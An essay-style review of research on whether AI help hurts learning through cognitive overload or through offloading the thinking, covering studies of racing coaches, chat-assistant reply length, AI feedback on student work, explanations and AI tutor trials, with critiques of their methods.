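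The projected line was also more precise than the spoken instructions. "Move to the left edge" doesn't specify how close to the edge to go or exactly when to get there, while a line on the track shows both continuously. Participants in both groups with spoken instructions complained about having to guess and asked for a visible line. The experiment therefore compared vague speech with an exact picture, and the picture might have taught people more simply because it contained more of the information they needed. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty added more to the burden than the amount of information did.

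They had included spoken positions partly because Wickens's theory favours speech during visual tasks such as driving. But their participants only watched and did not steer, so there was less competing work for speech to avoid. To explain why the picture seemed to do better, they used the modality appropriateness hypothesis, according to which the best sense for a piece of information depends on the task. That is reasonable for positions on a track, but with one theory that favours speech and another that favours pictures, they could have explained almost any result. The 1997 study of children and flashing diagrams would have supported a firmer prediction, because a listener who hears "the left edge" still has to search for it, much like someone looking at an unmarked diagram.

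Kaufman and colleagues also looked for a link between load and learning across all participants, dividing them into thirds by workload score. Those with medium scores after watching moved closer to the racing line than those with the highest scores, as we would expect if overload hinders learning. But people with the lowest scores before watching improved less than those with the highest, so lower load did not consistently go with better learning. Those earlier scores can't reflect the coach's guidance, which came later. Perhaps people who found the first laps easy were trying less hard, or already drove close to the line and had less room to improve. Both comparisons include the control group, and the researchers made similar comparisons for trust, confidence and expertise, which increases the chance that some would be statistically significant by chance.

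The experiment measured learning better than most studies of AI explanations do, because the participants drove without the coach. But they did so minutes later, on the same track, and the results come from a single fast lap. A quiz on the racing line, given the same day, provided weak evidence that the projected-line group had learned more than the control group (p = 0.06) and the position-only group (p = 0.10). Participants' opinions were less informative, since 90% of them found the coach helpful even though a quarter of the participants had heard no explanations.

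Kaufman's 2025 dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, reprints the experiment in full and adds no new data on coaching. Its other two studies are about trust in self-driving cars. It states the lesson more broadly, recommending communications "tuned to learner cognitive limits and goals" and suited to the task, but the evidence for cognitive limits still comes from the same 41 people.

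Two more groups would make the overload account easier to test. One would see the projected line without hearing reasons, to show what the reasons add when the position is clear. The other would hear reasons along with spoken positions as exact as the line, such as "one metre from the left edge by the second marker". But exact spoken positions take longer to say and give the listener more to remember before the corner. It may therefore be impossible to remove all of the difference between speech and the line, since the line can show a whole path at once.

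## Long and unrequested help from chat assistants

Unlike the racetrack coach, who gave every driver in a group the same instruction, a chat assistant writes a new reply each time, and the learner has little control over its length or content. If the programming student asks why her loop misses the last account, she may get the answer along with advice to switch to a dictionary, three tests to run and a warning about the printed password. Each addition introduces a goal she wasn't working on. She has to decide whether to pursue it now or remember it for later, and if she asks about dictionaries, the next reply may add something else.

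Chat also lets her stop reading, scroll back up, or ask for one point at a time, which the drivers couldn't do. So whether long replies overload people depends partly on how they handle them, and transcripts of real conversations contain some evidence of what they do.

In *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 34 finance and accounting professionals estimated the value of a fictional, struggling tyre manufacturer in merger talks. They had up to ten hours and could use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked. Their messages averaged 34 words, and the replies averaged 404, about twelve times as long.

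### Estimating load from a transcript

Lepine and colleagues estimated people's mental effort from their conversations with the AI, because stopping them to rate it would have interrupted the work. They listed the small subtasks in a valuation, such as choosing a discount rate, and paid 87 finance professionals to correct the list. Then they marked every mention of a subtask by the person or the AI in more than 2,000 pages of transcripts.

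The intrinsic load score for each subtask is the sum of its scores on seven characteristics, including how much judgement it needs, how open the solution is and how far it depends on other subtasks. A subtask gets the same score whatever the person doing it already knows, so the score measures the subtask's complexity more than the person's intrinsic load.

The researchers estimated extraneous load from how poorly a reply fitted what the person was working on, with a worse fit giving a higher estimate. Software turned the text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It then compared the subtasks the person had raised with those in the reply, to check whether the reply dealt with them and whether anything it added was related. The researchers also used a map of finance concepts to penalize replies that strayed. Suppose someone asks how to project cash flows and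 the reply discusses how to choose comparable companies. A general measure of topic would barely penalize this reply because both tasks are part of valuing a firm, but they belong to different phases of the work.

These estimates describe text, and Lepine and colleagues call them proxies. Nobody recorded the participants' effort, reaction times or eye movements. The extraneous estimates correlate moderately with readability formulas and with a language model's estimates of load, but nobody has checked them against ratings or a secondary task. They could be too high or too low. A participant could skip an irrelevant paragraph with almost no effort, while a reply that stayed on the subject for 2,000 words might overwhelm a reader and still get a low score.

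### Better and worse valuations

Valuation experts, with a median of 18 years' experience, graded the finished reports on 101 subtasks. The main analysis covers 1,178 observations, each of one person's work on one subtask. It produced roughly this equation for the grade, on a scale from 0 to 5:

grade = 2.81 + 0.35 × AI content − 0.15 × intrinsic load − 0.47 × extraneous load

"AI content" is how much of the AI's text ended up in the report. Each quantity on the right side of the equation is measured in standard deviations from its average. If AI content and extraneous load were both one standard deviation above average on a subtask, the equation gives 2.81 + 0.35 − 0.47 = 2.69, slightly below the 2.81 for an average subtask. In other versions of the analysis, the coefficient for AI content ranged from 0.32 to 0.35 and the coefficient for extraneous load from −0.47 to −0.49. Half a point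 is a moderate difference, since the grades had a standard deviation of 1.74.

Lepine and colleagues also looked separately at three kinds of poor fit: the AI introducing a subtask the person hadn't raised, drifting towards distant concepts, or leaving out something the person had asked for and then had to ask for again. When they put all three into one model, only the new subtasks were significantly associated with lower grades (−0.27). Drift had looked harmful when analysed alone, but the association disappeared once they accounted for subtask switches.

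So extra material on the same subject may do much less harm than a change of subject. A longer explanation of why the loop stops early gives the student more to read, but she doesn't take on a second goal as she would if the assistant moved on to dictionaries. Complexity also seemed harmless when participants introduced it themselves. Those who raised several closely related subtasks in their own messages tended to get better grades.

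Extraneous load seemed to lower less experienced workers' grades more. In the less experienced half of the sample, an increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a grade 0.61 points lower. In the more experienced half, the drop was 0.22 points and not significant. Cognitive load theory predicts this difference, because experts' schemas should leave them more capacity to make sense of a muddled reply. But the comparison is between groups of only 20 and 13 people, and years of experience was an odd measure of skill, since more experienced people got lower grades overall.

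All of these results are correlations, because Lepine and colleagues didn't assign anyone to receive more or fewer changes of subject. A participant who doesn't understand discount rates will probably ask vague questions about them, get replies that wander off topic and do poor work. The same person might have done equally poor work with perfect replies. The analysis adjusts for how complex a subtask is in general, but not for how hard a particular person found it, as Lepine and colleagues acknowledge.

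They also measured the quality of a report, not what its writer learned. When extraneous load was higher, people used more of the AI's text, and using more of it went with better grades, which offset about 29% of the direct loss. But someone who pastes in a paragraph they haven't understood may improve the report without learning how to value a company. Lepine and colleagues suggest that persistent load could keep novices from building schemas, but leave this for future research.

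### From one message to the next

Load might also build up over long conversations. Lepine and colleagues scored each message for clutter and drift and tested which earlier messages predicted the score. People's messages resembled their own previous ones (0.27), and the AI's replies resembled its own previous replies (0.17). A cluttered question tended to get a slightly more cluttered reply (0.09), but a cluttered reply did not reliably lead to a more cluttered question (0.015, p = 0.67).

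A muddled conversation therefore tends to stay muddled, but there is little sign here that the AI's muddle makes the person muddled too. Lepine and colleagues suspect that training is part of the reason. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of single replies, and people may favour a reply that covers everything in a rambling question over one that clarifies the question. They didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that some parts of a valuation are confusing, so everything written about them is confusing for several turns.

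Clutter in a message is also a poor guide to how much its writer is thinking about. The programming student's message would score well if she typed a short, clear question about dictionaries, even if she was still puzzling over the last answer about her loop.

### Repeated questions and requests for clarification

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, about half on finance and half on health. The conversations came from people in the United States who had agreed to share their chat histories for payment. All three researchers work at Stripe Partners, a consultancy.

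One of their two signs was a message in which someone said they hadn't understood a reply. They trained a language model to recognise these. The other was a question that repeated an earlier one. To find repeats, they removed common words such as "the" and calculated

similarity = the largest of L, J and 0.85 × C

L measures how closely the letters of the two messages match in order. J is the number of words the messages share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, and C is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter message. A message counted as a repeat if the similarity was 0.72 or more.

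This rule flags people who are getting on well as well as those who are stuck. For example, someone might ask "What is the interest rate on a car loan?" and then ask the same about a home loan. The messages share three of their five distinct words, so J is only 0.6, but L is about 0.84, which is high enough to count as a repeat. The first answer may still have been clear, and learners often ask parallel questions like these.

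Wang and colleagues found that people who got longer replies were less likely to repeat themselves, the opposite of what we would expect if long replies overloaded them. In both finance and health, each additional word in the average reply was associated with about 0.3% lower odds of a repeat, or about a quarter lower for every 100 words. Longer replies may answer questions more fully. But people who get them may also send fewer messages, which gives them fewer chances to repeat themselves, and the analysis doesn't adjust for the number of messages. In finance, length by itself had no significant association with requests for clarification.

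Combinations of features were more informative:

- In short replies, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated questions. This advantage shrank as replies got longer, and in finance it disappeared at about 600 words.
- In finance, longer replies went with more requests for clarification when the text was dense with nouns, verbs and adjectives, and with fewer when it was not.
- Also in finance, replies with short words and sentences went with more requests for clarification when they were long.

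The vocabulary result held for both subjects. The other two did not appear in the health conversations, so they may not apply more widely.

Wang and colleagues explain these patterns with a "conversational complexity budget". A reader can cope with one demanding feature, such as dense wording, if the rest of the reply demands little, but not as easily when other demands are already high. The idea resembles element interactivity because the total burden depends on how demands combine. They present the budget as a way of thinking about the results and acknowledge that they didn't measure anyone's capacity. They also haven't yet specified how much of the budget a given feature uses, so almost any combination of results could fit the idea.

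People's odds of asking for clarification also varied with the purpose of the conversation. People trying to learn about finance had about 2.6 times the odds of those in conversations without that aim, while people looking up a simple fact had lower odds than others. Cognitive load theory would predict this, because learning requires people to connect unfamiliar ideas. But good students also ask for clarification, so a request isn't necessarily a sign of overload. Learners who give up halfway through a reply leave no sign of difficulty, though they may be the most overloaded.

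The odds of a repeated question were about four times as high in conversations with Gemini as in those with ChatGPT, even after Wang and colleagues accounted for length, vocabulary, formatting, topic and purpose. People chose their own assistant, so this doesn't establish that Gemini is harder to understand. It does suggest that counting words and syllables misses much of what goes wrong in a conversation, such as replies that don't answer the question.

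### Experiments with longer replies

Experiments can separate the effect of a long reply from the reasons someone received one. Wang and colleagues cite two experiments, but only one was designed to control reply length.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of an AI's answer affects how well people spot its mistakes. They gave 24 people 15 critical-thinking problems, each with an analysis and conclusion by ChatGPT, and asked whether the AI's answer was correct. Eight answers were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed only the conclusion, so that it no longer matched the reasoning.

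People rejected an estimated 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. When the AI was right, length made little difference, and people accepted 71% to 81% of its answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers give readers enough information without overwhelming them.

The evidence for that is weak. The margins of error overlap, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71% for medium answers and from 17% to 49% for long ones. The researchers also didn't set the lengths in advance. They sorted ChatGPT's answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds afterwards, so each problem came with only one length. There were seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length, and the medium ones may simply have contained easier mistakes. Even the longest answer had well under half as many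 words as the average reply in the valuation study. Many people use chat assistants that write replies longer than 150 words, so that length alone is unlikely to overwhelm them.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue*, controlled length directly. They gave 142 people in a laboratory a faulty digital recorder and had them complain about it to a customer-service chatbot for at least four minutes. Each person got one of four chatbots at random:

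| Chatbot | Words in its prepared replies | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Long, high information | 2,004 | 7.3 bits |
| Long, low information | 1,822 | 6.8 bits |
| Short, high information | 1,212 | 7.1 bits |
| Short, low information | 493 | 6.1 bits |

To measure information, they used Claude Shannon's formula for entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of all the nouns and verbs that one particular noun or verb makes up. The result is higher when a text uses more different words and uses them more evenly. A text with 7.3 bits is as varied as one that uses about 158 nouns and verbs equally often, and a text with 6.1 bits is as varied as one that uses about 69. The formula therefore measures variety of vocabulary, which may not match how many facts a customer has to take in.

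People who used the long chatbots rated their cognitive load 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who used the short ones. People given more information rated it 0.7 points higher than people given less. People who reported more load also felt more tired of the conversation and were more inclined to avoid such chatbots in future.

Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, this experiment is better evidence than transcripts that longer replies raise reported load. The effect of information is less certain, since the high-information chatbots also used about 450 more words on average. Both results are weakened by the scale, because only one of its four statements is about mental effort. The others say that the chatbot's language was complex, that its replies were unclear and that it dealt with the complaint ineffectively, so an annoyed customer would get a high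 score without having thought hard. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with eye-tracking data and got similar results, but people look longer at longer text.

Higher cognitive load doesn't necessarily mean overload. A customer who wants a refund for a broken recorder also isn't trying to learn, so their irritation at a long reply doesn't show that such a reply would teach less to someone who wants to understand the recorder.

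### AI comments on student work

Feedback on essays and exercises is more relevant to the claim about learning, because a student who gets a page of comments usually has to work on several things at once. *Generative AI in K-12 Education* (2025), a study of school students who used a writing tool called CyberScholar, reports that students found the comments wordy and repetitive, and that some had trouble understanding the language. One teacher wrote that the students were "very engaged in revision" but overwhelmed, and asked for much shorter comments in simpler English. A teacher at another school said that students were slightly overwhelmed by a "tremendous amount of feedback" but found it helpful and interesting.

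These complaints cover different problems. One student said the AI kept repeating itself and that its only real advice was to make the writing more "nuanced". Cutting the repetition would have solved that student's problem without removing any advice. A student who gets eight separate criticisms has a harder problem, because shortening the feedback means leaving some of them out.

AI also seems to find more to criticise than people do. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compares comments by language models and human assessors on academic writing by graduate students for whom English is a second language. The assessors judged each text on several criteria, such as the logic of its structure. The models always commented and found problems, while the human assessors sometimes made no comment or made one that didn't identify a problem. The models wrote much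 longer comments and found more problems when asked about one criterion at a time than when asked about all of them together.

Designers can get more specific comments, with more concrete corrections, by having the software ask about each criterion separately, and each comment may be worth having. But if the software passes them all on together, the student gets more advice on more goals than a human assessor would have given.

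Teachers who check AI comments before students see them could remove long or unrequested help, but many don't change anything. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 comments that language models had drafted on students' short answers, mostly in chemistry and computing. The 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite each draft, and they accepted 78% unchanged. About half never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most often changed around two-thirds of theirs.

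When teachers did edit a draft, they usually shortened it. Edited drafts fell from 48 words to 41 on average, almost exactly the length of the drafts teachers left alone. Teachers also tended to replace explanations and strategies with plain corrections. For example, an edited comment on the student's loop might tell her to change the condition in line 14 without explaining why the loop stops early.

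Borchers and colleagues show what these teachers preferred, which may not be what helps students most. A teacher might cut an explanation because it would overload the student, because it was wrong, or because they planned to explain the point in class. Cutting the reason for a correction could make the comment easier to act on but less useful for learning, if the reason is what the student can use next time. The drafts were also short to begin with, and a 48-word comment on one answer is much less to read than a page of advice on an essay.

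In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) studied how students in an online web development course responded to AI feedback. When a student submitted a wrong program, the system could add an AI comment to the test results. After a longer comment, the student tended to take longer to resubmit, was less likely to get the next submission right, and tended to need more attempts after that. The analysis of the next submission covered 4,437 cases.

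Overload could explain this, but so could the number of faults in each program. A program with several faults probably gets a longer comment and takes more attempts to fix, however well the student understands the comment. Mihaylova and colleagues say that their comparisons don't identify the effect of the feedback. They also can't tell whether students read it, because the data only show that the system attached a comment to a submission.

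The course also compared different kinds of comments. One format gave a guided hint about a single problem, and another gave a broader diagnosis with less guidance towards the solution. Later in the study, the system usually chose between them at random for students who had opted in, and then often kept the same format for later attempts at an exercise. This comes close to varying the number of comments per round, but the formats also differ in how much they help with each problem, so either difference could explain a difference in results.

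Mihaylova and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of the same formats and a third that gave broad guidance. Students who got AI comments in any of the three formats solved exercises faster than students who got none, and less guidance did not generally work better. If every extra issue overloaded students, the single-issue format should have had a clear advantage. But the exercises were small, and students could fix one problem and run the program before reading about the next.

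How quickly students solve the current exercise is also a measure of their performance with help. Mihaylova and colleagues studied a final project on which students got no direct AI comments. Students who had received AI comments earlier in the same part of the course were less likely to solve the project's steps. However, these students already differed from the others on project steps they had begun before receiving their first comment. The comparison therefore can't show whether the comments reduced learning or whether struggling students were more likely to get them.

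## Whether overload or too little thinking explains poor learning

If the AI comments did leave those students less able to finish a project alone, the reason may be that they copied the corrections without thinking about them, rather than that they were overloaded. Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to do mental work, and people can offload nearly all of a task to an AI. According to the offloading explanation, people learn little from AI because they don't do enough of the work themselves.

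People learn an idea by working with it, such as by using it to solve a problem or connecting it with something they know. Educational researchers call this effort cognitive engagement. When an AI gives an answer along with its reasons, a student can use the answer and skip the reasons, however short and clear they are. Offloading the thinking to the AI can therefore explain why a student learns nothing from a one-line correction, which overload can't explain.

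Too little thinking also fits much of the evidence on effort. In Bergh and Vassar's programming experiment, the students who used ChatGPT reported a smaller rise in effort and did worse on the later questions. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, the gain from AI faded for students who had it write for them. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools, only 20 of which gave strong causal evidence. They concluded that AI tools can ease students' mental burden while reducing deeper thinking. If too much load were the usual problem, easing the burden should have helped students learn.

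### What each account predicts

Suppose the assistant gives the programming student a corrected loop and a long explanation of why the old one missed the last account, and she learns nothing. If the explanation overloaded her, a shorter one should teach her more. If she copied the loop and ignored the long one, a shorter explanation should make little difference, because she still has no need to read it.

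The assistant could instead keep the explanation and leave out the corrected loop. The learner would then have to use the explanation to repair the loop herself, so she should learn more if the offloading account is right. If the overload account is right, she should learn no more, because she would have slightly less to read but would also have to work out the repair while keeping the explanation in mind. If she was already at her limit, she should learn even less.

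Or the assistant could ask her to try a fix before it replies. The offloading account again predicts more learning, because she has to think about the loop and may discover what she doesn't understand. The overload account predicts little or no gain for a beginner, because searching for a solution takes up capacity she needs for learning.

| Change to the AI's help | Overload account | Offloading account |
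|---|---|---|
| Shorter explanation | More learning | Little change |
| Explanation without the answer | No gain, or a loss | More learning |
| Learner answers first | Little or no gain, or a loss | More learning |

The overload account makes these predictions only when the material is near the limit of what the person can handle. It gives no reason to expect poor learning when the explanation is one easy sentence.

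### Explanations with and without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested two of these changes in online experiments about food. People saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. One question tested what the person already knew, the next came with some kind of help, and the last tested what they had learned. The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

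learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. If a score fell, the researchers divided by the score before instead.

Every participant got three kinds of help, each for a different set of facts. For some facts, they learned only whether their answer was right. For others, they also got a one-sentence explanation after answering. For the rest, they got advice from a simulated AI, in a form that differed between experiments. The AI was always right, though the researchers told participants it might be wrong.

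| Form of the AI's advice | People | Learning with the AI | Learning with an explanation after answering | Learning with "right" or "wrong" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.325 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.121 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.138 |

When the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation, people learned significantly more than they did from minimal feedback (hearing only whether they were right). A replication with 270 people confirmed this. When the AI gave both a recommendation and an explanation, people chose better meals at the time but learned no more than they did from minimal feedback.

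Overload is a poor explanation for that result, because a sentence about avocados is too short to overload working memory. In the first experiment, people also learned more from the same sentences when they came after an answer than when they came with a recommendation (0.325 against 0.206, p = 0.018), so the length of the explanation can't account for the difference.

The comparison between the AI that recommended a meal and the one that only explained is less direct, because they were tested in separate experiments with different people. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid crowd workers. This difference is less worrying because the replication used only volunteers. The screens also differed in where green arrows pointed, which was to the recommended meal when there was one and to the explanation when there wasn't. Some of the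 people shown a recommendation may therefore have missed the explanation. If so, they still failed to engage with the explanation rather than being overloaded by it.

People who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation had to think about each question, yet they learned no more than they did from minimal feedback. This counts against a simple version of the offloading account. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining the explanation with what they knew. But people who answered first and then got an explanation as feedback did learn, even though they didn't have to combine it with what they knew either. Perhaps people pay more attention to an explanation when they know for certain whether they were right.

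Gajos and Mamykina didn't measure load, and they inferred engagement from how much people learned, so the offloading account is open to the same charge of circularity as cognitive load theory. They did ask people in the third experiment and its replication how much they enjoy thinking hard. Among people given explanations alone, those who enjoy it more learned more (0.388 against 0.255), which is some independent evidence that effort matters. The experiments measured learning very soon after it happened, since paid participants typically finished the whole study in about six minutes.

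### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

An AI that recommends an answer can still teach something if its explanation addresses what the person was probably thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The AI recommended pilates for one character, Natalie, who is 62, inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

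A conventional explanation listed every reason for choosing pilates: its intensity suits Natalie, it serves both her goals, and she can do it indoors in a group, as she prefers. A contrastive explanation gave resistance training as the choice many people would make and covered only the difference between the two, which is that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely human choice with a model trained on the choices of people who had no help.

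Each of the 628 people in the analysis made five choices alone, 14 with one kind of help or none, and five more alone. The AI was right about 71% of the time. These are the average scores on the last five choices, adjusted for the first five:

- 47% with contrastive explanations based on the likely human choice;
- 43% with contrastive explanations based on the person's own choice, which they made before seeing the AI's;
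- 41% with contrastive explanations based on a randomly chosen exercise;
- 39% with conventional explanations;
- 32% without AI.

Contrastive explanations based on the likely choice beat conventional ones by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.02) and no AI by 0.65. The comparison with no AI may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers excluded people who scored close to chance with the AI's help but didn't apply that rule to people without it.

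Both accounts can explain why the contrastive explanations worked better. These explanations lead people to compare two choices, which takes thought, but they also leave out every point on which the choices agree. Buçinca and colleagues expected them to help partly because they are shorter and easier to take in.

Explanations with random comparisons also left out the shared points, yet people learned barely more from them than from conventional explanations. This suggests that leaving things out isn't enough, and that it helps to address a mistake the person might make. But this is weak evidence, because the advantage of likely comparisons over random ones was not significant (p = 0.09). A random exercise also probably differs from the AI's choice in more ways than a likely one does, which would have made the explanations with random comparisons longer.

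Having people answer first again brought no clear benefit, even though the AI's explanation could then address the choice they had actually made. Contrastive explanations also didn't make people more critical of the AI. People who saw them followed its wrong advice 58% of the time, the same rate as people who saw conventional explanations. Buçinca and colleagues point out that when the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was even worse.

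At the end, everyone answered one question about mental demand, and the five groups' answers did not differ significantly. Offloading should lower demand among people who had an AI to rely on, and overload should raise it among those with the longest explanations. But a single question asked after 24 choices is too crude to rule out either explanation.

### Making people think before they accept

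Designers can also interrupt people with a question before letting them accept an AI's work, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested these interruptions with 214 people who reviewed AI drafts for five writing tasks, such as a report on 971 words of product reviews. Each draft came with the AI's plan for writing it, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in each plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

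People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than people who considered what might fail, but not significantly better than people who were asked no question. Answering both questions was no better than looking for assumptions alone. Ratings on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39), so there is no sign that two questions overloaded people or that one question made them work noticeably harder.

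Even the benefit of looking for assumptions is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions was the least accurate. The adjustment also reversed which tasks were easier, so right and wrong answers may have been swapped in one of the two analyses. Nobody was tested on writing or reviewing without the AI, so the experiment measured how well people caught errors, not whether they learned.

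### Less effort and the illusion of speed

People may offload work to AI partly because they misjudge how much time it saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 401 people predicted how long simple tasks would take with and without AI. Another 836 people did the tasks, which ranged from naming Olympic medallists to summarising an article. People expected AI to save more than a minute per task, but completion times with and without it did not differ overall. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

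People with AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on average on a seven-point scale. The score combines mental demand with feelings such as stress and being rushed, so it isn't a pure measure of load, but the lower score fits the idea that AI spares people work. It might also explain the illusion, since a task that feels easier may seem quicker. A student who finds AI help easy, and therefore thinks it efficient, has little reason to work without it.

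On one task, however, people who used GPT-4o took almost two minutes longer than people working alone. The task was to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example about rain and rainbows, and GPT-4o tended to give long answers that were hard to follow. Yu and colleagues found that people using it spent most of their time reading and using the answer, not writing the question. So AI can reduce the thinking people have to do on most tasks but add to it on another. The study looked only at acceptable answers and didn't test learning, so the extra time shows that wordy answers slowed people down, but doesn't show that they caused overload.

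### AI tutors in schools and universities

Trials in real courses last long enough to affect what students know months later, though they provide less evidence about why. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes two by Jing Liu's group at the University of Maryland. One followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that gives step-by-step help. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on an end-of-year test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that more motivated students may have both practised more and scored better anyway.

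In the other trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 university instructors, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without an AI assistant that could draw on their course materials. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower, and participation in online coursework 0.90 lower, among students with access than among students in other sections of the same course without it. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

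This is weaker evidence for offloading than it looks, because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If those 15% accounted for the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations in grades, their own grades would have had to fall by about 0.37/0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations, enough to put an average student below 99% of the class. Students who never opened the assistant can't have offloaded work to it or been overloaded by it, so other differences between the sections may explain much of the result.

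The assistant also gave direct answers by default, and at the end of term only two instructors had it set to guide students instead. We can therefore learn little from the trial about an AI that makes students do the work. Barshay reports no measure of cognitive load for either study, so we can't tell from their opposite results whether overload or too little thinking explains poor learning.

Two other trials tested AI tutors that withhold answers or are part of structured practice. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the maths site Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but practice on the site without the AI produces similar gains. Withholding answers makes students think only if they stay in the conversation,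 and Barshay (2026) describes the obstacle in her title, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues studied more than 6,000 middle-school students using a maths practice program and randomly gave some of them an AI tutor within it. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, results were most encouraging for students who had the AI and also had to master each exercise before moving on, but their gains were only marginally significant. The offloading account predicts this pattern, because students who have to show mastery can't just collect answers. But requiring mastery also stops new material from arriving before students have dealt with the old, which should reduce load.

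### Desirable difficulties

Offloading can harm learning even when the work it removes seems unproductive. In 1994, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and harder but improve later memory. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and recalling a text instead of rereading it. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who had practised recalling it, but less after a week. An AI that removes such difficulties could likewise improve a student's work at first but leave her knowing less later.

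Cognitive load theorists reply that a difficulty uses working memory, and that a learner who is already at her limit has none to spare. They expect difficulties to help when the elements of the material can be learned separately, and to do harm when many elements interact. The experiments described earlier fit this, since having to produce the answers helped students with the definitions but not with the mathematical problems. Bjork similarly thinks a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the knowledge to overcome it.

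Researchers disagree about where that limit lies. Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued in 2015 that the benefit of practising recall shrinks or disappears as material becomes more complex. Karpicke and William Aue replied that year that the pair had left out studies in which recall helped people learn complex texts. They added that element interactivity has no exact measure, so researchers can call material complex or simple to suit the result.

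The nutrition quiz was at the easy end of this range. Almost anyone can use one fact about avocados to work out which meal has more fat, but some people may not be able to work out why a dictionary makes the loop repair unnecessary when they have four comments to consider and no corrected program. The finding that people learn more without a recommendation could therefore reverse for harder material, but the experiments with food and exercise don't test this.

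### Skimming because there is too much to read

Too much information can also cause too little thinking. Suppose the programming student gets a page of comments, sees how long it is, and scrolls down to copy the corrected program. She would react quickly in a vibration task and truthfully report little effort. A researcher would probably conclude that she had offloaded the work, though she might have read and thought about a reply a quarter as long.

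Something similar seems to happen to professionals. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers working with AI coding agents mostly described what happened when everything went right and showed little deeper analysis of the agents' work. The paper explains this as a shortcut that saves mental effort. Its title suggests that the amount to read was part of the reason.

The student could be skimming for either of two reasons. The page might be long but easy, so that she could understand all of it but doesn't think it worth her time. Or the comments might depend on each other so much that trying to understand them would overload her, and she gives up before she starts. Paying her to read everything would help if the page was only tedious, but not if it was too complex. A shorter reply might help in both cases, so its success would not show why she was skimming.

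Offloading can also lead to overload later. If a student copies the corrected program this week, she won't learn how a dictionary works, so next week's explanation, which relies on this, will contain more that is new to her.

Researchers could separate the accounts by extending the earlier test of simultaneous comments. Students would get the same four interacting comments, either all at once or one at a time. Half of each group would also get the corrected program, and the rest would write it themselves. Some students, chosen at random, would earn money for answering questions about the comments, to give them a reason to read everything. All students would have the same amount of time and take a test without AI a few days later.

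If offloading is the main problem, students who have to write the corrections should learn more, whether the comments arrive together or one at a time. If overload is the main problem, students who get the comments one at a time should learn more, and having to write the corrections should help least, or even do harm, when all four comments arrive together. If students skim by choice, those who get all the comments at once should learn less only when they aren't paid to read them. If they learn less even when paid, and react slowly to the vibrations while reading, overload is the better explanation.

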